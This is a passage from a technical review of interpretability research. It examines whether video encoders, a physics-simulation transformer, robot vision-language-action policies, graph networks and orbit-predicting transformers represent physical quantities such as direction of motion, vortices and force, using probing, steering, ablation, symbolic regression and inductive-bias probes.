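| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that local attention matters for direction. Image classification barely changed, so the ablation did not simply ruin the activations. At the largest thresholds, classification accuracy also fell, to 11.2%, so classification is a useful control only for moderate ablations.

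The middle rows also help show whether the plausibility judgement reuses the direction feature. Removing attention within three time steps left direction fairly readable, at 0.83, but plausibility fell almost to chance. Removing the smaller neighbourhood in both space and time nearly destroyed the direction readout, yet plausibility stayed well above chance. If the plausibility judgement depended only on the linearly readable direction, it should have failed in the second case. This is better evidence for separate features than the angles are, although the encoder might still hold direction in a form that the probe did not detect.

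### Steering the direction of motion

To estimate how many dimensions hold a variable, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, projected out the dimensions it used, and fitted another probe to what remained, repeating this until the probes failed. Roughly a third of the way through the network, plausibility required about 20 features and direction required 40 to 50. Near the output, direction required up to 80.

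Many individual units responded most strongly to one direction of motion, and together these directions covered the full circle, much like those of motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex. But changing only the two-dimensional circle formed by these units did not steer direction effectively.

The team then steered the model at layer 8 of the 24 layers in V-JEPA 2 Large, changing the activations so that chosen probes from the sequence would output a target angle. They report that steering with one probe left an error above 80°, while steering with all of them brought it below 0.5°.

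The appendix describes a test of this on new videos. The researchers fitted the steering probes on 240 videos and a separate evaluation probe on another 103, then steered those 103 and applied the evaluation probe. The balls rolled in eight directions and the target was always 90°, so before steering the evaluation probe's average error relative to the target was 82.9°. Steering with 20 probes reduced this error to 11.9°, but with one to five probes it remained above 50°.

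Steering succeeds in this test if it changes the probe's output at layer 8, whether or not the forecast changes. The experiment shows that the steering directions work on new videos and affect a probe fitted on other data, but not that the encoder's later layers, or the predictor that V-JEPA uses to forecast features, depend on those directions. To test this, a researcher could run the predictor on the steered activations and compare its forecast with the features of a ball that really moves in the new direction.

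The paper gives the 0.5° value only in the main text and doesn't describe a separate probe for evaluation. If the value comes from the probes used for steering, it mostly confirms that the arithmetic works, because the procedure chooses activations that make those probes agree on the target.

The large number of dimensions is also compatible with a shared variable. Suppose a network stores a quantity in 50 equal copies and a later readout averages them. Raising one copy by 10 raises the average by only 0.2, but raising every copy by 10 raises it by 10. Raising all the copies together is still a movement along a single direction. A probe's direction may cover only a few of the copies, so steering with it can fail even though the network holds just one quantity. The same reasoning applies to direction of motion, although it is circular and so requires at least two dimensions.

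Joseph and colleagues state that their tests do not isolate contact dynamics or the inference of force. In the acceleration videos, for example, a constant force pushed each ball and every ball had a mass of 1 kg, so the force in newtons always equalled the acceleration in metres per second squared. A perfect readout of acceleration would also have been a perfect readout of force. To separate the two, the videos would need balls of different masses.

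### Adding vortices to a fluid simulation

In a model trained on simulated physics, a single direction in the activations seems to be enough. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) studied Walrus, a transformer trained to predict the next state of many physical systems, including fluids, exploding stars and chemical reactions. Walrus receives the values of physical fields, such as pressure and velocity, at every point of a grid.

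To find a direction for vortices, the team ran the model on simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Some flows formed vortices and others stayed smooth. The team averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. During a new forecast, they added a multiple of this difference to the activations just before the model's output stage, then rescaled the activations to their original size.

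Subtracting the difference removed vortices from the forecast, and adding it produced them in a smooth flow. The second result is more informative because Walrus predicts how the state will change at each step. An intervention that only suppressed those changes could leave a smooth starting state smooth, which would look like removing vortices, but it could not create new ones.

Fear and colleagues obtained similar results for diffusion, where steering blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids. They also found a direction by comparing recordings of the same flows at different frame rates, and steering along it made vortices form earlier or later. This third direction reflects the time between recorded frames rather than a physical property of the flow, such as vorticity or diffusion.

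The vortex direction also worked on other systems. It increased convection in a heated fluid and produced more rotating structures in a simulated gas, especially at shock fronts. In a chemical reaction with no fluid flow, it turned moving spots into spirals. These results suggest that the direction is not specific to shear flow. But a spiral in chemical concentrations is not a rotating fluid, so the direction may represent a spiral pattern more than the physics of rotation.

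Fear and colleagues call what they use a single direction, but it can also contain a lot of detail. For shear flow, it has a separate value for each position, time and channel, so it may encode where vortices usually form. For most of the transfers, they averaged over position and time, leaving one value per channel. On shear flow, this averaged version produced a smaller and less well-formed vortex, even at a higher strength, but it behaved more consistently. Subtracting the full version inverted the pressure pattern, whereas removing a vortex should flatten it.

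The researchers present these results as images and do not measure how closely the steered flows satisfy the equations of fluid motion. They found that a small push was enough when a flow was close to forming vortices, but a flow far from that condition needed a push so large that it distorted the pressure and velocity fields until they were no longer physical.

Joseph and colleagues take the contrast with their own results as a sign that compact variables depend on a model's training data and objective. They may be right, but the two studies chose their directions differently. A difference between averages can combine every copy of a quantity, while a single probe may cover only a few. The tests of success also differed, since producing more vortices requires less precision than setting an angle to within a few degrees. The comparison therefore can't settle whether video encoders lack compact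 variables or single probes are a poor way to find them.

### Speed and height in robot policies

When researchers change a policy's activations, they can observe the effect on the robot's movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for units associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up". Each unit in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the unit is. The researchers used each unit's vector to rank the words and other tokens in the model's vocabulary. They then selected groups of units that had related words near the top of their rankings and set the activity of those units to a fixed value while the policy ran.

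In simulation, they steered OpenVLA on ten long tasks, running each task ten times per setting. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. Both policies were steered, so this figure does not show how much either differed from normal behaviour. For "up", changing units only in the late layers produced most of the effect of changing them in all layers, while changing them only in the early layers had almost no effect.

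The team also steered π0-FAST, another VLA model, on a real robot arm. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations that varied in lifting height or speed, but whose instructions didn't mention the variation. Over ten runs, steering with the "low" units produced the lowest paths overall, and steering with the "slow" units produced the smallest movements between successive actions. The "high" and "fast" units barely changed the robot's behaviour. Randomly chosen units had little effect, and adding these words to the instruction worked less well than steering.

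The speed test on the real arm was less direct than the height test. To compare all the versions on the same observations, Häon and colleagues computed the steered actions but let the arm carry out only the unsteered ones. The test therefore measured the commands the steered policy would have issued at those moments. If the arm had moved more slowly, the policy would soon have received different images, and its later commands might have changed too.

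Speed and height are physical quantities, but they describe the robot's own motion, which the policy outputs directly. The experiment shows that steering can change how the robot tends to move, but not that it can change a property the policy infers about an object. A robot can also press hard while moving slowly. To test for force, a researcher could steer with units associated with "gentle" and measure the contact force while a controller keeps the speed constant.

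### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used injection to test whether VLA models represent a task or a particular path. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully carried out one task. They then gave the policy a different task and scene, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every step.

The researchers counted an override when the resulting action resembled the recorded task more than the instructed one. Some comparisons were too close to decide, so the table gives the override rate without and with these ties. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column uses the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commanded action and covers fewer episodes.

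| Model | Episodes | Success at the instructed task | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Injection nearly always prevented the instructed task in all five models, but π0.5 was the only one in which it reliably reproduced the recorded task by either count. A sixth model, ACT, served as a control without language, but injection did not change its actions, so the control provides no evidence either way.

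The team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm that either stacked blocks or put a soft toy in a bowl. Injection made the arm carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position and either closed on nothing or picked up whichever block was there.

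Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy uses a motor program tied to absolute positions, and that this explains why VLA models often fail when someone moves an object. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than the counts suggest. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate actions. This replaces almost everything the model has computed from the new scene, so we would expect the policy to replay the old path. In the original scene, even a policy that locates objects perfectly would have computed a path to the old position by those layers. Without the overwriting, the real arm did go to the displaced object. The experiment shows that the late activations specify a path, but not that the policy computed that path without using the object's position.

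Other tests by Grant and colleagues changed which task the robot performed. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of π0.5's vision-language part. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 simulated episodes, compared with 139 with the true instruction, 12 with the filler alone, and 6 with a random direction of the same size. The direction that worked identifies a task that the policy already knows, and nothing suggests that it represents a property such as weight or stiffness.

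The same information took different forms in other models. In SmolVLA, changing a single direction never restored the task, but a separate change for each word position restored it in 26 of 50 episodes. GR00T also responded to separate changes, but OpenVLA-OFT hardly did. Steering with one direction can therefore fail even when a model contains and uses the information, because of how the model arranges it across positions.

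Jeong and colleagues also chose OpenVLA-OFT for their probing and steering tests. Even successful steering could not show that the model has learned the particular representation in their theorem, because many other representations would allow the same readout.

Of the interventions on robot policies, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest to targeting a hidden physical property. They moved a belief vector from one door to another, and the information about which way the door opens transferred with it.

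### Information that is readable but unused

Interventions can also show that a policy does not use information that a probe can easily detect. Grant and colleagues trained probes to identify the kind of instruction a model had received, for example a correct, empty or negated one. The probes were more than 99% accurate in the late layers of all five language models. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it still completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

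When several tasks were possible in the same scene, π0.5 did use the instruction, and replacing it with an empty one lowered success from 92.6% to 5.8%. The network evidently held the instruction in both cases but relied on it much more when the scene left the goal unclear. Similarly, a policy might use a force signal when wiping a table but not when lifting a rigid can, so an ablation tested only on cans would be misleading.

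Grant and colleagues also list projecting out probe directions as a check on their probes for the robot's actions. They ran a related test on the last layer of π0.5's action generator, where a statistical classifier could identify which of four tasks the robot was doing with 71.9% accuracy. They replaced the 20 most informative of the 1,024 activations with values from another task. The robot still completed the instructed task in every trial for three of five task pairs, and in 67% of trials for a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 reduced success to zero for four of the five pairs.

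Either the model's choice of task does not depend on those 20 activations, or the other 1,004 contain the same information and compensate. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Activations outside their normal range

Steering can also create activations that never occur when the network runs normally. In a model of a soft fingertip, the activations for force and contact area usually rise together. Steering only the force activations could produce high force with almost no contact. The later layers were never trained on that combination, so their response may reveal little about how they normally work.

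Grant and colleagues measured this problem in π0.5. They fitted a distribution to normal activations from six tasks and calculated how far other activations lay from its centre, adjusted for normal variation. In one of the two layers they overwrote, the average distance was 18.0 for normal activations and 46.9 for those injected from four other tasks. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that contained 95% of the normal ones. Adding the four tasks to the reference distribution changed the averages to 20.0 and 32.9, so part of the gap came from the choice of reference.

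Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction moved them at least as far from normal. The resulting actions were closer to the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, near the 50% expected by chance, so abnormal activations alone do not explain why π0.5 repeated the recorded task.

This control is less conclusive for steering in general. In a space with a thousand dimensions, a random direction has only a small component along any particular direction, so it may have little effect because it barely overlaps with what the later layers use. A direction that does have an effect must overlap with something they use, but that need not be the quantity the researcher had in mind. For force, a better control would be a direction for contact area or arm speed, scaled to change the activations by the same amount.

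A gradual response to small changes is also more convincing than a dramatic response to a large one. The vortex experiments partly meet this standard, since weak steering produced slight rotation and stronger steering produced full vortices. Setting a whole layer to zero is an extreme change. In X-VLA, doing this to any single layer reduced success to zero, which shows that the model needs every layer but gives little evidence of what any of them represents.

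### Copies that survive an ablation

Ablation can fail in the opposite way, leaving behaviour unchanged when the network does use the quantity. If a network stores force in 50 places, it can still use the other 49 after one is removed. Grant and colleagues found signs of such redundancy with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Depending on the model, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs. Some of the removed features may have been irrelevant, but others probably had copies.

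Removing every direction that a probe can find addresses this redundancy, and Mehta and Baviskar did so for mass in their video encoders. But removing many directions may also remove other information. For example, Joseph and colleagues' 40 to 50 features for direction of motion could overlap with features for position or brightness. Removing the same number of random dimensions would show how much damage comes just from removing that many. Even thorough linear erasure may leave some redundant information, because later layers can use nonlinear combinations that a linear probe misses.

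The size of a signal is also a poor guide to its importance. In another test, Grant and colleagues passed π0.5's activations through a sparse autoencoder that averaged over the 50 positions used to plan actions. The reconstruction preserved more than 95% of the variance in the activations, but average task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The behaviour depended on differences between positions that made up less than 5% of the variance. A force signal could also account for that little of the variance and still determine whether the robot keeps its grip.

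A researcher could test whether a touch model uses force to predict its next sensor reading. They would keep the motor command fixed, steer the activations along the direction associated with higher force, and compare the predicted reading with real recordings. Presses with a flat-ended tool would be the most useful because they separate force from contact area. If the steered prediction also showed the contact patch spreading, the direction would represent a mixture of force and area. If the prediction matched the recordings, the researcher could then remove that direction, and any others from which force can be read linearly, to see whether the model still predicted the difference between light and firm presses.

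## Testing whether a model has learned a force law

Steering and ablation show what a network's output depends on under the conditions tried. A network that encodes force as a general variable should also apply the same law in situations outside its training. Researchers can test this only where they know the true law, so the studies here use simulated particles and planets. None of them involves a robot, a touch sensor or contact between solid objects.

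The results are mixed. Graph networks trained to predict accelerations developed internal signals that match the true forces. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, but when researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, the forces it predicted followed no sensible law.

### Adding up messages between particles

A graph network treats each particle as a node and each pair of particles as a connection. For every pair, a small network computes a message, a vector that depends on the features of the receiving particle *i* and the sending particle *j*. The graph network adds up all the messages that arrive at a particle, and another small network converts the total into a prediction:

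message *eᵢⱼ* = message function(particle *i*, particle *j*)

predicted acceleration of *i* = update function(particle *i*, sum of *eᵢⱼ* over all *j*)

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of particles, and a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But the messages start out as arbitrary vectors, and the training loss compares only accelerations.

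*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a graph network's messages can come to represent forces. A larger study, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), trained separate networks for each force law, using groups of four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. The inputs included every particle's mass, charge, position and velocity.

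### Why the messages have to match the forces

Both papers give a short argument, which the 2019 paper describes as non-rigorous. Consider one receiving particle, ignore its mass for now, and write *g* for the update function. Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With a single neighbour that sends message *e₁* and exerts force *f₁*, the prediction must equal that force, so *g*(*e₁*) = *f₁*. Likewise, *g*(*e₂*) = *f₂* for another neighbour alone. When both are present, the messages add up and so do the forces:

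*g*(*e₁* + *e₂*) = *f₁* + *f₂* = *g*(*e₁*) + *g*(*e₂*)

A continuous function with this property is linear. If the messages have as many components as the force and *g* can be inverted, each message is the inverse of *g* applied to the force. The messages are therefore a linear transformation of the true forces, such as a rotation or a stretch.

For example, each message might hold the sum and difference of a force's two components. Forces of (3, 1) and (1, 2) then become messages of (4, 2) and (3, −1), which add up to (7, 1). Half the sum and half the difference of those two numbers give (4, 3), the correct total force.

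The addition step removes much of a network's usual freedom to recode its latent state. For instance, a message could not hold a force's strength and angle, because adding the strengths of two forces does not generally give the strength of the combined force. Two pushes of 3 N and 4 N at right angles combine into a push of 5 N, but their strengths add up to 7 N.

The argument fails if the messages have many more components than the force. With 100 components in a two-dimensional world, the update function can ignore most of what it receives, so a message can contain the force along with anything else. A network trained on a fixed number of particles can also compute the forces outside the messages. In Cranmer and colleagues' example, the messages carry each sender's properties and the update function computes the forces from them, a method that might fail when another particle is added.

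They tested this by training networks on either four or six bodies in three dimensions and then changing the number of bodies. When messages had more than three components, the error rose steeply as bodies were added. Networks with two or three components performed better. This is direct evidence of how the networks perform in new situations, although the force law stayed the same. Two components cannot hold a full three-dimensional force, and the researchers suggest that those networks learned a projection of it.

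### How closely the messages matched

The 2020 study compared four kinds of message. One had 100 components and no restriction, and another had as many components as the force. The other two also had 100 components, but with a penalty for using more than necessary. An L1 penalty adds the absolute size of every component to the loss, which pushes unneeded components towards zero. A KL penalty makes the messages noisy and raises the loss for every component that differs from standard Gaussian noise.

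To score a network on a force with n components, Cranmer and colleagues selected the n message components that varied most (or had the largest KL penalty). They then fitted each one as a linear combination of the true force components. The table gives the R² of these fits.

| Force law | No limit | Same size as force | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
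| Charge, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/*r*, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/*r*, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/*r*², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/*r*², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

Prediction accuracy barely reflected these differences. On the two-dimensional spring, the test error was 0.047 with no limit on the messages, 0.046 with messages restricted to the size of the force, and 0.045 with the L1 penalty. On charged particles in two dimensions, the error was 52 for the L1 network and 50 for the network with restricted messages, but the L1 network's main message components were unrelated to the force.

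The unrestricted messages may still have contained force despite their low scores, because this test predicts activations from force, while a probe predicts force from activations. A message component that mixes force with many other things scores badly here, even if a probe could recover the force by combining all 100 components. The argument above suggests that such a probe would work on any network that predicts well for any number of particles. Restricting the messages leaves little in them besides force.

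### From messages to an equation

Researchers must already know the force to look for a good linear fit. They can use symbolic regression without knowing it, because the method searches for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The software combines variables, constants and operators at random, keeps the formulas that fit best and alters them. Longer formulas usually fit better, so the researchers choose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity.

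In the two-dimensional 1/*r* simulation, for example, the best formula of complexity 14 had an average error of 2.48. At complexity 16 the error fell to 0.47, and at complexity 22 it was still 0.38. The rule therefore selects the formula of complexity 16:

message component = (4.59*m₂*Δ*y* − 15.5*m₂*Δ*x*)/*r*²

Here *m₂* is the sender's mass, and Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between the particles along each axis. Δ*x*/*r* and Δ*y*/*r* give only the direction, so the strength is proportional to *m₂*/*r*, which matches the law.

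The method also recovered a force that switches off when two particles are less than 2 units apart. But when the team applied the same software directly to raw data from whole simulations, it found only formulas that fitted poorly. The graph network had made the search manageable by dividing the problem into pairs of particles.

Some failures look reasonable at first. For a three-dimensional spring, one network with the KL penalty gave 0.57Δ*y* + 0.32Δ*z*, a force that grows with distance but has no resting length. The same spring and penalty counted as a success in a separate comparison with other software. Cranmer and colleagues make no general claim about when the search will work.

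The variable recovered also depends on what the network adds up. The team used the same particle data to train a graph network that sums energies instead of forces and derives the motion from the total. Symbolic regression on this network gave the correct interaction energy for charged particles, proportional to *q₁q₂*/*r*. Its prediction errors were often similar to those of the force-based networks. Force and energy are both physically sound ways to describe the same data, so the architecture determined which one was recovered.

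A formula can also generalise better than the network it was extracted from. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how concentrated dark matter is around each clump in a simulated universe, leaving the densest fifth of the clumps out of training. The network's average error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the dense clumps. A formula extracted from the network had errors of 0.081 and 0.089 on the same two sets. The formula describes the network well within the training range, but the network departs from it outside that range. Recovering an equation from a network therefore does not prove that the network itself applies a general law.

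### SymTorch and the missing mass

The method now exists as a software package, described in *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026). The package records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part of a network and fits formulas to them. It can then replace that part with a formula and let the rest of the network continue training.

The newer study repeated the particle experiment with four force laws in two dimensions and added another way of restricting the messages. Training starts with many message components and gradually switches off those that vary least, until the number left equals the number of dimensions in the system. The table compares how often each kind of message led to a formula of the correct form. The 2020 study counted force laws, whereas the newer one counted single message components.

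| Messages | 2020 study, laws recovered | SymTorch, components recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Same size as force | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| KL penalty | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Gradually reduced | – | 8 of 8 |

The newer count uses a loose standard, because it includes components whose formula contains only one of the two axes. In the unrestricted spring network, both components examined contained only Δ*y*, so together they lacked half of the force. Still, an unrestricted network can evidently develop components that resemble a force without being required to.

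Tan, Soubki and Cranmer also point out that the messages may not be forces. For the 1/*r* and 1/*r*² laws, the recovered formulas contain the mass of the sending particle but not that of the receiving one. The force in the 1/*r*² simulation is *m₁m₂*/*r*², and leaving out the receiver's mass *m₁* gives the acceleration, *m₂*/*r*². The network can make the same predictions by sending forces and dividing by *m₁* in the update function, or by sending accelerations and passing on their sum.

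The formulas given for springs and charges contain no mass, so in those cases they are forces, since an acceleration would require dividing by *m₁*. The update function already receives *m₁*, so the message can leave it out, whichever physical quantity that produces. This simple explanation covers both results, and the derivation allows for it because the linear transformation may depend on the receiving particle's features.

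These networks therefore learned an interaction that transfers between pairs of particles, and in some cases to larger groups. Each network had data from only one force law, so the experiments do not show a single force variable that works for gravity, springs and charges.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters and no built-in structure for forces. The training data were 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulation left out the attraction between planets, which would have been slight.

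The transformer received the positions of the bodies at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the model to predict the right bin, as a language model predicts the next word. They also tried continuous coordinates, but bins worked better.

The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. It could also continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

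To test whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, the team fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true force vectors for 1% of the observations, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

For comparison, they built a simple method, which they call an oracle, that receives the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicts the force at a new point from the two most similar labelled points. Its force vectors were accurate, so the labels were enough for a method that already had the right variables.

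### Five formulas for gravity

In a larger test, the team fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 two-body systems for training and 1,000 for testing. They then applied symbolic regression to five random samples of its predictions, calling each sample a galaxy. The true law is *m₁m₂*/*r*².

| Sample | Recovered formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m₂*) |
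| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m₁*)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m₁*) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m₂*)) |

Three of the formulas do not contain distance. The same procedure recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, and symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when none fits well. If the network's errors were irregular, the search could return five different formulas even if the network had not learned five laws. The results still show that the network's predictions were far from Newton's law.

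The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass can't be inferred from the orbit, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on it. The researchers partly compensated by adding two labelled points from every test orbit to the training data, but the transformer then had to memorize a separate scale for each orbit. The test on our own solar system avoids this problem because the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

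Another check suggests that the hidden masses don't explain the whole failure. The team trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, so that both bodies move and their paths contain information about both masses. The recovered formula was *m₁*/*e*^*r*, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

A small experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mostly poor results too. Each model received an orbit with ten force values and had to fill in the other 440, without being told that the values were forces. The models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

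### The inductive bias probe

A Newtonian model should handle other quantities as well as force, so Vafa and colleagues designed a broader test, the inductive bias probe. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data fit several. If a model has learned Newtonian mechanics and sees a few examples of a new quantity, it should generalise from them using masses, relative positions and velocities, because these make up the true state.

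The procedure for orbits was as follows:

1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the output is a different linear function of the true state.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer on each dataset.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. Compare how similar the answers are for each pair of inputs with how similar they are for an oracle that receives the true state.

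If two moments in different orbits have nearly the same state, each copy should give similar answers for both, whichever function it learned. The transformer often gave different answers in such cases, and similar answers when the states were very different. The model trained on two-body systems still did poorly when fine-tuning included two points from each test orbit.

This procedure examines how a model learns, whereas an ordinary probe examines what the model's frozen activations contain. The researchers prefer this procedure because a probe may be able to read many different descriptions of the state from a network but cannot show which one the network uses.

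In the same test, transformers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello were more likely to treat two different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This suggests that a network may learn only what its prediction task needs instead of the full state. A slip predictor that did this, for example, could not distinguish two grips with the same slip ratio.

### From ellipses to forces

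Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit transformer failed and which changes might help. They first examined its 7,000 coordinate bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the network initially has no information that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours. In the released model, a linear readout recovered the coordinate from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the learned map of the coordinate improved with more data and worsened with more bins. Under their fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same map quality.

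Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker because gravity depends on distance, but this seems too strong. The bin determines the coordinate, and the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so later layers must have been able to use position in some form. A poor linear map could still make force harder to compute.

They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, using simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed star. Small errors quickly accumulated when the network predicted from its own output, sometimes sending the planet into the star. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust. After they tuned the noise level, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size tested.

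Even so, the network became clearly Newtonian only after the researchers shortened its context, the number of past positions it receives. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes at the best layer for each quantity.

| Past positions received | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler's description allows. With two, it has to work from the current motion. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

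2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms come from the input, so the network mainly has to compute the acceleration. For a planet of fixed mass, acceleration is proportional to the force. Shortening the context therefore means the network is trained almost directly to predict force.

Both networks contain a fair amount of information about both descriptions, and they differ mainly in how precisely they encode each one. The long context also gave more accurate predictions, especially many steps ahead, so an engineer who chose between the networks by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses.

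The short context probably would not solve the original problem. Two positions are enough to determine the next one in this study because all of the simulated stars had the same mass, but star masses vary tenfold in the data of Vafa and colleagues. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so the network would need at least a third position.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would generalise far beyond its training data. Their evidence comes from probes, though, and the earlier transformer failed a different test. Comparing the two models directly would require fine-tuning the short-context network on a few force labels and applying it to new orbits.

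### Why the results differ

The graph networks had several advantages over the orbit transformer. They received the masses, had to predict acceleration, and could combine influences only by adding messages. Once each message was limited to as many components as the force, it had little room for other information. The transformer had to infer the relevant masses and predict positions, and it could combine past observations in any way that helped its predictions.

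The physical systems differed as well. A planet attracted only by its star follows a fixed ellipse. The size, shape and orientation of that ellipse, together with the planet's timing, determine every future position, so a model could predict the motion accurately without learning the force. Several particles that attract one another generally don't follow such simple paths, and pairwise forces describe their motion much more compactly.

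Whether a network learns a force law from orbits also depends on its architecture. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network trained on orbital data, with Newton's laws of motion built into the architecture. It would also be useful to keep an ordinary transformer and train it on strongly interacting bodies, where fitting ellipses no longer works.

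### Missing or hard to reach

The orbit transformer could have encoded a force variable and still failed after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's answers fit the labels, and with few labels, many different changes can produce that fit. If force were present only in an early layer, or as a small nonlinear signal, the model might learn a shortcut based on position before it learned to use the force signal. Where the information was located mattered in the same way when researchers fine-tuned a video encoder on force labels.

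The Othello experiments show that a model can do badly on the inductive bias probe, which uses small datasets, and still contain useful information about the state. The pretrained transformer was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.624 against 0.843). But when Vafa and colleagues trained both models to report which colour had more pieces, the pretrained model was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so pretraining had made this property of the board easier to learn.

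Liu and colleagues write that forces failed to emerge in the orbit transformer's internal representations, but the original experiments tested the model's answers after fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues analyzed the released model, they examined the vectors for the bins, not force in the later layers. A more direct test would train a linear probe for the rescaled force at every layer and compare it with the same probe on an untrained copy. If the probe scored much higher on the trained network, the rescaled force would be present but hard to reach through fine-tuning. If it scored poorly on both, the trained network might still encode the force nonlinearly.

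A more practical test would be to fine-tune both copies on increasing numbers of force labels and compare how many each needs to predict force equally well. If the pretrained copy needed as many as the untrained one, learning to predict orbits would not have made force easier to learn, even if a probe could read force from the pretrained copy's activations.
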